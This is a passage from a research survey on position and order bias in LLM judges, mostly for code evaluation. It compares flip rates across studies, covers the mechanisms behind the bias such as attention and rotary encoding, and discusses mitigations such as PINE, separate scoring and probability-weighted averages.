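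| Prometheus 2 7B | 55% | 50% | 43% |

The last four judges were trained specifically for judging but were no more consistent than the general models. The remaining two of the 13 are small reward models, which output a number instead of a written verdict, and their scores do not depend on order.

Subtracting each percentage from 100 gives an upper limit on the flip rate, because the remainder also includes verdicts that the software couldn't read. GPT-5 flipped on at most 14% of completions, 24% of edits and 17% of chats. Llama's limit in chat is 58%, but some of that may be unreadable output, since chat answers are the longest. Their median length is about 5,500 characters, against 530 for edits and 110 for completions. However, GPT-5 mini was most consistent in chat, so longer answers don't always make a judge less consistent.

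The paper's text gives the difference between the two accuracies as 8 to 24 points for general models, but its table shows 39 points for Llama in chat.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with developers. On edits, GPT-5 gave a consistent verdict on 76% of pairs, but only 53% of those verdicts matched the user's choice. Every judge's agreement with users was close to chance on this task. However, the users' choices are themselves a somewhat unreliable standard. When human annotators looked at 30 of the edit pairs, their majority agreed with the original user on only two thirds.

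### Do developers lean to a slot too?

If developers tend to take whichever answer comes first, some of the choices that Mittal and colleagues treated as correct would also reflect order. Their completion pairs come from a tool that Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built to collect developers' votes and described in *Copilot Arena*. The tool stacks two suggestions in the editor, and the developer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab for the bottom one. This gives reason to expect a lean toward the top suggestion, because most editors already use Tab to accept a suggestion and the bottom one takes an extra key. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared.

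The researchers randomised the order to keep any position bias out of their rankings, and recorded which model was on top for each of the 11,604 votes. A swap test would hardly work on people, since developers would remember the two completions they had just compared. With random order, average bias can be measured without a swap test. If neither position has an advantage, the top suggestion should win half the votes, give or take about one percentage point. A larger deviation would indicate bias, though this method can't identify which individual votes the order decided.

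Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, used a similar design for whole data analyses, with code, charts and a written report. Their 779 users cast 2,038 votes between pairs of analyses, with the slots assigned at random and the models' names hidden. For part of their study they extended the Bradley–Terry model with a term for the slot:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta + \eta_a - \eta_b + \alpha z)}}$$

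Here η is each model's strength, *z* is the difference in a feature such as the number of figures, and δ is the remaining preference for slot A. With a δ of 0.2, slot A would win 55% of the comparisons between equally good analyses. Sun and colleagues left δ out of their leaderboard formula and rely on the random order of the answers instead.

Both teams designed against the possibility that developers favor an answer because of its position, but that doesn't show how large the bias is. Even a clear bias among developers wouldn't change the consistency figures for LLM judges, which don't depend on what the developers chose. It would only limit how well any judge could match the developers, because no judge can predict a choice that depended on which answer was on top.

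### Judges from 2026

The models in the code studies above date from 2025 or earlier. The best source for newer ones is *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges on general material in March and April 2026. It measured position bias, which is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from one half, on 2,391 comparisons of chat answers from MT-bench. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. For 17 of the judges, it also reports flip rates on MT-bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in mathematics, coding and other subjects where one answer is objectively correct.

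| Judge | Position bias, MT-bench | Flip rate, MT-bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
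| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |

On JudgeBench, the two most accurate judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers were swapped, partly because a judge with an error rate of 4% in each order can change its verdict on at most 8% of pairs. Answer order may not have caused the few changes that did occur. For both models, the reported agreement between repeated runs implies that two identical requests gave different verdicts on 2% to 3% of pairs, about as often as two requests with the answers swapped. By contrast, swapping the answers changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 38% of pairs, while its single runs departed from its majority verdict only 6% of the time.

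Most judges changed their verdict more often on JudgeBench than on MT-bench, with averages of 17% and 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often on MT-bench, probably because they could work out the right answer on JudgeBench, while the better of two chat replies is often a matter of taste.

The flip rates are a safer guide than the position-bias column, which ties may distort. If every verdict named a winner, a position-bias value of 0.192 would require the judge to flip on at least 38% of pairs, twice the rate the same study reports for Qwen3-8B. But MT-bench allows ties, and if a tie counts as a comparison the first answer didn't win, ties alone can move the value away from zero, which might explain the mismatch.

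Newer models are not always less biased. The researchers predicted that three recent models with built-in reasoning would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o from 2024. To keep the judges comparable, the researchers turned reasoning off or limited it wherever they could, so the same models might do better with it on.

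Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which compares Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Stronger judges had less position bias but still had some, and only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next brought a robust overall gain.

*Reliability without Validity* also shows how a fixed order can ruin a test of judges. The standard software for RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, puts the preferred answer first every time. A judge that always said "first" would then be 100% accurate. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

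$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement, calculated from how often each slot appears in the judge's verdicts and in the human labels. Suppose the correct label is always "first" and the judge picks the first slot 90% of the time. The observed agreement is 90%, but picking the first slot at random 90% of the time would give the same agreement, so the chance agreement is also 90% and kappa is 0. This is true of every judge, however good, when the correct label never changes. After the researchers assigned the slots at random for each pair, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

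CodeJudgeBench stores each item as an instruction, a good response and a bad response, so anyone who pastes the answers into a prompt in the stored order will run into the same problem with code.

The newest judges in the study came out in March 2026. There appears to be no published swap test on code for models released since then.

### Why the studies disagree

Claude Sonnet 4's flip rate differs in each of the several studies that include it. It flipped on 7% of pairs from MT-bench and 15% from JudgeBench. On developers' choices, it flipped on at most 18% of pairs for completions, 19% for chat and 28% for edits. Since the model is the same, the differences must come from the material and the method.

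The choice of measure makes the headline figures look further apart than they are, or closer together. Converting them to flip rates gives a fairer comparison:

| Published result | Flip rate it implies |
|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap in *CodeJudgeBench*, 14 points | at least 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on test writing in *Bias in the Loop*, gap of 24 points | at least 24% |
| GPT-5 on edits in Mittal and colleagues, 76% consistent | at most 24% |
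| Llama-3.1-70B in chat in Mittal and colleagues, 42% consistent | at most 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench in *Reliability without Validity* | 38%, measured directly |

The 14 points from CodeJudgeBench mean that the most affected judge flipped at least 14% of its verdicts. GPT-5's 14% on completions is the most it can have flipped, so the matching figures don't show that the two judges flipped equally often.

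How consistent a judge is when the answers are swapped probably depends most on how close the two answers are. In the completion pairs, the two suggestions differ by a median of only five lines, and a developer may have preferred one because of habits or plans that the judge can't see. In each CodeJudgeBench pair, one program is definitely broken, so a judge that can find the fault has a firm basis for its verdict. A judge could therefore be steady on CodeJudgeBench but erratic on the completion pairs.

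The studies also differ in their instructions and settings. MT-bench lets a judge declare a tie, while the code studies make it choose a winner, so some of the verdicts that flip are ones where the judge was undecided. The judges in *Bias in the Loop* ran at a temperature of 0.6 and those in *Reliability without Validity* at 0, so random variation probably affects the results of *Bias in the Loop* more. The consistency figures from Mittal and colleagues also include some random variation.

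## Why does the order of the answers change the verdict?

In the simplest account of position bias, the judge estimates how much better one answer is than the other, then adds a fixed bonus for whichever answer is in a particular slot. If the estimated difference is larger than the bonus, the same answer wins in both orders. If it is smaller, whichever answer is in the favored slot wins.

For the median task, let *d* be the copying answer's perceived lead over the in-place answer, and let *b* be the bonus for the first slot, which is negative if the judge prefers the second. The copying answer's total lead is then

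$$d + b \ \text{ when it comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when it comes second}$$

The verdict stays the same if |*d*| is larger than |*b*|, because both totals then have the same sign, and flips if |*d*| is smaller.

Suppose the judge adds half a point on a ten-point scale to whichever answer comes first, and it overlooks the sorting. Before that bonus, it rates the copying answer at 8.3 and the in-place answer at 8.0. The copying answer then wins 8.8 to 8.0 if it comes first, but loses 8.5 to 8.3 if it comes second. A judge that detects the sorting might rate the in-place answer at 5.0, which is far too low for half a point to change the verdict.

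Only the perceived difference enters the sum, and for code it can be far from the real one. The two median functions are nearly identical, and a judge that only reads them has to work out what `sort()` does to the caller's list. If it doesn't, it sees only a docstring and some small differences in style. (Judges also react to comments and variable names, which is a separate bias.) A subtle bug can therefore make a large real difference but almost no perceived one. The slot then determines whether working code or code that corrupts the caller's data wins, which matters far more than which of two equally good essays wins.

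### Close contests flip more often

If this account is right, verdicts should flip more often when the two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues tested this with 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B in both orders. On DevBench's software design tasks, the judges compared class diagrams, sequence diagrams and architecture plans from ten models with a human reference. The only program code in the study is therefore in MT-bench's ten coding questions.

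Shi and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they calculated each model's win rate from the judge's own verdicts, counting ties and verdicts that flipped with the order as half a win. They defined the quality gap as how far that win rate was from 50%. Every judge was most consistent when a model nearly always won or nearly always lost, and least consistent when the contest was about even.

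Part of this pattern is built into the measure. If we ignore ties, the judge picks the model in both orders on a share *W* of pairs, picks its opponent in both orders on a share *L*, and flips on the rest. The win rate is *W* plus half the flips, so its gap from 50% is |*W* − *L*|/2. Consistency is *W* + *L*, and the gap can't exceed half of that, so a large gap guarantees a consistent judge. A small gap is possible at any level of consistency. For example, a judge that steadily preferred one model on half the questions and the other model on the rest would have perfect consistency and a gap of zero. The drop in consistency near 50% is therefore a real finding, and it agrees with the 2023 result that GPT-4 mostly changed its verdict on pairs it had scored within a point of each other.

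Shi and colleagues also looked for the variables that best predict consistency. They used the AIC, a score that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra variable. The table shows how much worse the score became when they removed each variable.

| Variable removed | MT-bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 753 | 415 |
| Which judge | 718 | 1,794 |
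| Kind of task | 68 | not in the final model |
| Which model wrote the answer | 30 | 35 |
| Length of the answers | 1 | 7 |

Neither final model included question length or total prompt length. Task type may have dropped out on DevBench because its 14 "tasks" are mostly different criteria applied to the same few types of design document. These findings are correlational, since the researchers collected the verdicts first and looked for patterns afterwards.

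The judge's large role fits the account, because each judge can have its own *b*. But a single judge's *b* also varies, which is a problem for the account. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of pairs from MT-bench and 23% from DevBench. Llama 4 Scout, from an additional set of open models, fell from 79% to 12%, and on nearly all the other DevBench pairs it chose whichever answer came second. The two benchmarks used different prompts, only one of which allowed ties (the paper's main text and appendix differ on which). Within MT-bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on most others.

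Gemini 1.5 Flash's many flips on MT-bench split almost evenly between the slots. A fixed bonus *b* can't explain this, because it would send them all to the same slot. Random variation can't explain it either, because this judge gave the same verdict every time Shi and colleagues repeated a prompt. So its slot preference must have changed from one pair, or one kind of question, to the next.

### Can a narrow verdict predict a flip?

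If this account is right, a judge's first verdict should help predict whether swapping the answers will change it. The first answer leads by *d* + *b* in the first run, so flips should come from narrow wins for the preferred slot. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested several such predictors on 534 pairs from JudgeBench with four small open judges. The judges always chose their most probable next word, which removed most random variation. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

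They measured how narrow a win was by the gap between the model's scores for the two possible verdicts. The table shows how often each predictor gave a pair that flipped a higher risk than a pair that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Verdict margin | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |

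The margin predicts moderately well for the largest Qwen judge and hardly at all for Llama. Either the slot preference varies from pair to pair, or the margin poorly measures the perceived difference once the judge has written out its reasons. The second predictor, a simple classifier trained on the judge's activations (the numbers inside the model) just before the verdict, did better for every judge. This does not show that the judge uses the same information to reach its verdict.

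Textual similarity explains even less. In their study of news summaries, Zarei and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.876 for pairs whose verdict flipped and 0.868 for pairs whose verdict didn't, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They conclude that position decides the verdict when the judge can't detect a difference in quality. The test was weak because all the summaries were near paraphrases of about the same length. Similarity would be an even worse guide for code, where changing one character can break a program.

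The effect of order seems to depend on the quality being judged. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-5-mini analyse pairs of summaries and then compare them on one quality at a time, with ties allowed. When the order was swapped, it reversed its preference on 20.3% of pairs for informativeness and 0.2% for coherence. The judges often called a tie on coherence. Informativeness requires checking which facts each summary keeps, and the judge tended to name a winner even when it could not do so reliably. Looking for a bug is probably more like checking facts than judging how well a text flows.

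### The slot and its name

The standard prompt labels the first answer "Assistant A", so a preference for the letter A would look exactly like a preference for the first slot. A researcher can separate the two by adding prompts that label the first answer B. If the first slot adds *b* and the letter A adds *l*, the first answer gains *b* + *l* under the usual labels and *b* − *l* under the reversed ones. Half the sum of these gains is the effect of the slot, and half their difference is the effect of the letter.

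In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, an engineer at the AI governance nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, found that judges across eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with labels that have no natural order, such as "ID_123" or a plain symbol, reduced this preference by 4 to 7 points but often did not remove it. That reduction would leave the average at 54% to 57%, compared with 50% for an even split, so the letters may account for roughly half of the effect.

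That estimate is rough. Padolsey gives no margins of error, the material was general text, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. However, the test changed the labels directly, so it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The effects of wording were also unpredictable. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second answer by more than 5 points.

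### Attention and position encoding

The order of the answers can affect the verdict only if the model processes the two positions differently. An LLM processes text as a sequence of tokens and builds a representation of each one over many layers. Every layer includes a step called attention, in which each token takes in information from other tokens. Two parts of attention depend on the order of the tokens.

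Causal attention lets a token take in information only from tokens before it. If the copying answer comes first, the model represents it without information about the in-place answer, but can use the copying answer when it represents the in-place one. Swapping the answers reverses this. Position encoding gives the model each token's position. The most common type, rotary encoding, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours the answer closer to the verdict.

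Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue from the design of the models that position bias can enter only through causal attention and rotary position encoding, because every other operation handles a token the same way wherever it stands. They also gave Llama-3-8B a question with twenty documents, one of which contained the answer, and tested the effect of blocking attention between the documents. The results suggest that causal attention favours distant text and rotary encoding favours nearby text. If so, the two effects oppose each other, and their balance could differ between models and prompts.

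Wang, Zhang and colleagues then changed both parts in existing models, without any retraining. Their method, PINE, has two steps:

1. Each answer can take in information from the other, in both directions. Within an answer, text still runs forwards only.
2. The answers lose their original positions. The model calculates how relevant each answer is to the token it is processing, ignoring position, and treats the more relevant answer as the nearer one.

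This calculation doesn't depend on which answer came first, so it follows mathematically that swapping the answers can't change the verdict. An experiment was needed to test whether the altered models could still judge well.

RewardBench, one of their test sets, includes pairs in six programming languages that match a working function with a buggy one. These are the average accuracies over the six languages:

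| Judge | Ordinary judge, random order | With PINE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 61% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76% | 84% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 85% | 93% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 86% | 93% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 88% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 98% |

This is close to what the simple account predicts. The two smallest judges can't distinguish working code from buggy code, so removing the slot preference leaves their verdicts no better than chance. The best judge nearly always finds the bug, so removing the preference improves its verdicts little. The judges in between often lean weakly toward the working code, and the slot preference can override that.

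The gains are probably overstated, though. On RewardBench's reasoning section, which combines these code pairs with mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 80.3% with the correct answer first and 66.0% with it second. Random order should therefore give about 73%, but the paper reports 65.3%. PINE's 73.4% is eight points above the reported figure but about equal to the average of the two fixed orders. Measured the same way, Llama-3-70B gains between three and four points and Qwen1.5-72B loses almost seven. PINE certainly makes verdicts independent of order, but it is less clear how much it improves their accuracy.

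Stopping the answers from attending to each other and giving them the same positions also removes the effect of order, but it lowers the judge's accuracy more. When the researchers did this, Llama-3-8B's score on the reasoning section fell to 56.5%. The judge seems to need attention between the answers to compare them at all.

### Attention heads and output circuits

Each layer divides its attention among many heads, which work in parallel and can pick up different relationships in the text. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the heads that carry position bias in 41 open judges and switched them off. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off heads chosen at random. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. A small set of heads is responsible for a third to a half of the effect,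 and the rest must come from elsewhere in the model.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested whether the judges' activations predict the correct answer better than their stated verdicts do. On benchmarks where length misleads the judge, a classifier trained on the activations was far more accurate than the judge itself. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out the correct answer, the classifier was 54.8% accurate, compared with 54.5% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both orders. The judges there apparently had little hidden knowledge of the right answer for position to override. In terms of the simple account, *d* was close to zero, or favored the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

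Some of the bias could also arise at the last step, when the model turns a judgment into a letter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of models contradicting themselves when the output format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

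Researchers traced the circuits involved, the small sets of connected components that produce a given behaviour. In five open models, they found a shared part in the middle and later layers that forms the judgment, followed by separate parts for each output format. To test this, they recorded the shared part's activity while the model gave a top rating and inserted it into a run that would otherwise have ended in "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive one in at least 99% of cases on three of the four tasks that had a reasonable number of examples. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked in 97% of cases on one task but in about 5% or fewer on the other four, so the judgment can evidently be present without reaching the output.

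A preference for the letter B could arise in these final parts, which would fit the effect of labels in Padolsey's tests. But Feldhus and colleagues intervened on output formats and did not swap answers, so the circuits they describe are only an analogy for position bias.

### Why judges lean in different directions

Judges differ in which slot they favour, even within one model family. Across all of RewardBench, Qwen1.5-4B scored 29.5% with the correct answer first and 76.6% with it second, while Qwen1.5-110B scored 87.2% with it first and 75.7% with it second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the strength of the preference also varies widely. Among the summary pairs where order affected the outcome, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

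The layout of the prompt can reverse which answer position a judge favors. Zarei and colleagues placed the news article either before or after the two summaries and required the judges to pick a winner. The table gives the share of summary pairs in which each position won both before and after the summaries were swapped.

| Judge | Article before: first slot / second slot | Article after: first slot / second slot |
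|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. Because the researchers moved the article and kept the summaries the same, this is evidence that layout causes the change. Smaller changes matter as well. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the researchers gave it the option of a tie, even though it used that option on only one of 1,200 pairs.

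Nobody seems to have run the same test on code, but layout may help explain why Qwen3-32B's preference reversed between code generation and code repair in *CodeJudgeBench*. The repair prompts include a faulty program and an error message, which could be enough to shift the preference. Moving a bug report from above two proposed patches to below them is therefore a good reason to repeat the swap test.

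## Does scoring each answer on its own avoid the problem?

Scoring each answer on its own removes the judge's preference for one position, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. The order in which it scores the answers doesn't matter either.

The scoring prompt may still have to list the meaning of each score, several criteria or a whole batch of answers in some order. If a certain layout raises every score by half a point, the difference between any two answers stays the same, but more answers may clear a fixed pass mark, such as the thresholds in FrontierCode. A layout that raises some scores and lowers others can also change which answer wins.

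### The order of the score options

Scoring instructions often describe each score from 1 to 5, so the judge faces something like a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open judges score each text ten times, rotating the list of scores so that each one appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

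Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how many individual scores change. Five judges scored answers to general questions with an ordinary prompt and then with altered ones:

| Change to the prompt | Share of scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Score descriptions in descending or random order | 19% to 46% |
| Letters or Roman numerals instead of the numbers 1 to 5 | 16% to 52% |
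| A reference answer added, labelled as worth 5 | 35% to 49% |

Most of the changes in the first two rows were one point, and they had little effect on the judges' overall accuracy. GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark correlated with human scores at 0.57 under the usual order, 0.58 under the descending order and 0.59 under a random order.

The last row shows how strongly a reference answer can influence a score. It does not measure an order effect, because the researchers added the reference and never moved it. When the reference was labeled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the answer being graded a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 generally brought the judges' scores closer to those of humans, so many of the changes it caused were improvements.

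These percentages also include random variation, since Li, Dou and colleagues did not repeat the unaltered prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related change and ran their normal prompt twice. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. Even with the normal prompt at a temperature of 0, seven judges gave the same answer the same score only 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

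On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score under the normal and reversed scales 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time. In a repeat run, Gemma matched its earlier score 98% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 86% of the time. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4, which means most of GPT-5.4's score changes would have happened without the reversal.

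### Several criteria or several answers in one prompt

When a judge scores one answer on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated lists of four criteria for summaries and six for stories. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between a criterion's average scores in two positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

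They also ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the score options in a fixed order and once by averaging the scores over ten orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of that difference may come from ties. At a temperature of 0, a judge using a fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores, and averaging over ten orders can separate tied answers. Correcting for order took little extra computation. For the judges that benefited, three orders brought about two thirds of the improvement that ten did, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

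Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt avoids the issue. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), putting all the criteria into one prompt lowered both accuracy and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also marked more criteria as met, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list. These experiments used general text, but code benchmarks with checklists, such as *ArtifactsBench*, could have the same problem if the judge fills in the whole list at once.

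When several answers are scored in one prompt, the judge sees rival answers again. People do this to save money, since the instructions appear only once. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), open models graded 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. One task was marking short science answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, which is fairly close to grading code. On that task and on judging harmful comments, putting items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of pass/fail decisions for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items, changed far fewer decisions.

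For example, when the judge graded one student's correct answer alone, it gave the label "correct" a 97% probability. In two of three random batches, the same judge marked the answer "partial", again with high confidence.

Accuracy barely registered any of this. The smaller models' AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, moved by no more than 0.033. Xie and Alanwar explain why with a simple model. Suppose each item has an underlying score, the item passes if its score is above the median, and the batch accounts for a share *D* of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random batches give different decisions with probability

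$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

That is 4.5% of decisions when *D* is 1%, and 14.4% when *D* is 10%. A disturbance too small to affect the average quality of the scores can still reverse many individual verdicts.

The order of the other items and the item's own position caused most of the disturbance, but 11% to 22% came from which items shared the prompt. Shuffling a batch can't remove that part. More than half of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine orders of each batch.

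Stronger models may be less sensitive to position, though not uniformly. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025), GPT-4o scored passages for a search engine almost the same way in a batch as one by one. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave much lower scores to all passages except those at the very front of the batch. Single-answer grading therefore needs a separate prompt for each answer to avoid position effects.

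### Half the pairs end in a tie

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues had ten open judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the scores within each pair of one working and one broken program. Between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied, depending on the judge. The table also gives each judge's accuracy with ties counted as half correct, next to its accuracy in pairwise grading, averaged over both orders.

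| Judge | Correct | Wrong | Tied | Accuracy, ties as half | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 41.8% | 12.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 9.7% | 51.6% | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 38.2% | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.7% | 70.8% |
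| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 64.8% |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 50.9% | 71.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 66.8% |

The two accuracies appear to cover the same pairs. Both sets of percentages are consistent with a total of 1,011, the number of code generation pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark later grew to 2,103 such pairs, on which Qwen3-14B's pairwise accuracy is 72.4%, but that figure isn't comparable with the accuracy from separate scoring. Both methods also need two calls per pair here, either one to score each answer or one to compare the answers in each order.

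For Qwen3-14B, the percentages correspond to 460 correct pairs, 77 wrong and 474 tied. Over all the pairs, separate scoring is almost six points less accurate than pairwise grading. When the two scores differ, the working program gets the higher one 86% of the time, compared with 75% accuracy for pairwise grading, but those 537 pairs are probably the easier ones, where one program has a fault that the judge can find.

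If pairwise grading was also right on 86% of the 537 separated pairs, it must have been right on about 62% of the tied pairs to reach its overall accuracy. Seeing both programs together apparently helps the judge notice differences that its separate scores don't reflect.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the ties, which seems right for most of the judges. But ties can't fully explain the results of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which gave the higher score to the broken program more often than to the working one.

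Ties are common partly because a program is either correct or incorrect, so a judge that finds no fault in either program has good reason to give both a 5. In the median task, a judge that overlooks the sorting might give both answers the same score, which at least avoids naming a winner without grounds. In a pairwise test, it would have to pick one, and the order of the answers could determine which.

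### Getting finer scores out of the same judge

A longer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that changing the scale from 1 to 9 to a scale of 1 to 99 raised GPT-4o's ties from 17% to 20% of pairs from RewardBench, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 35% to 24%.

They had more success averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose that for the copying answer, the judge assigns 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 9, and for the in-place answer, 90% to an 8 and 10% to a 9. The most probable score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 8.1. Among the pairs that had tied on the nine-point scale, the better answer had the higher average about 70% of the time.

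RewardBench's reasoning section, which includes the code pairs, showed large gains. These are the accuracies without a written explanation before the score:

| Judge | Separate scores, most probable | Separate scores, average | Best pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 81.9% | 87.6% |

Pairwise grading, with the results of both orders averaged, still did better. Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities also requires access to those probabilities, and it works less well when the judge explains itself first, because by then one score usually has nearly all the probability. This is a drawback for code, where the most accurate judges in *CodeJudgeBench* all reason at length before they answer.

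### The same answer scored twice

Separate scores also keep the judge's random variation. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times on identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

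When the judges labelled summaries as factually consistent with an article or not, alpha was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. With two labels, the disagreement expected by chance is at most about 50%, so two runs disagreed on at most 34% of summaries for Llama, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Qwen. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, repeatability depended on the quality being scored. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency.

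*Rating Roulette* also includes a pairwise test on MT-bench, in which Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of conversations. That figure does not measure separate scoring. The gap between the two tests also does not show that pairwise grading is less stable, because the tasks were different and one of them allowed ties.

Turning off the randomness made the labels repeatable but no more accurate. Qwen's accuracy against human labels was 79.2% with the randomness off, 79.4% for an average single run and 80.6% for a majority vote of the three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off hurts performance. The benefit of voting is clearer than this loss, which for all three judges was smaller than the usual spread between runs.

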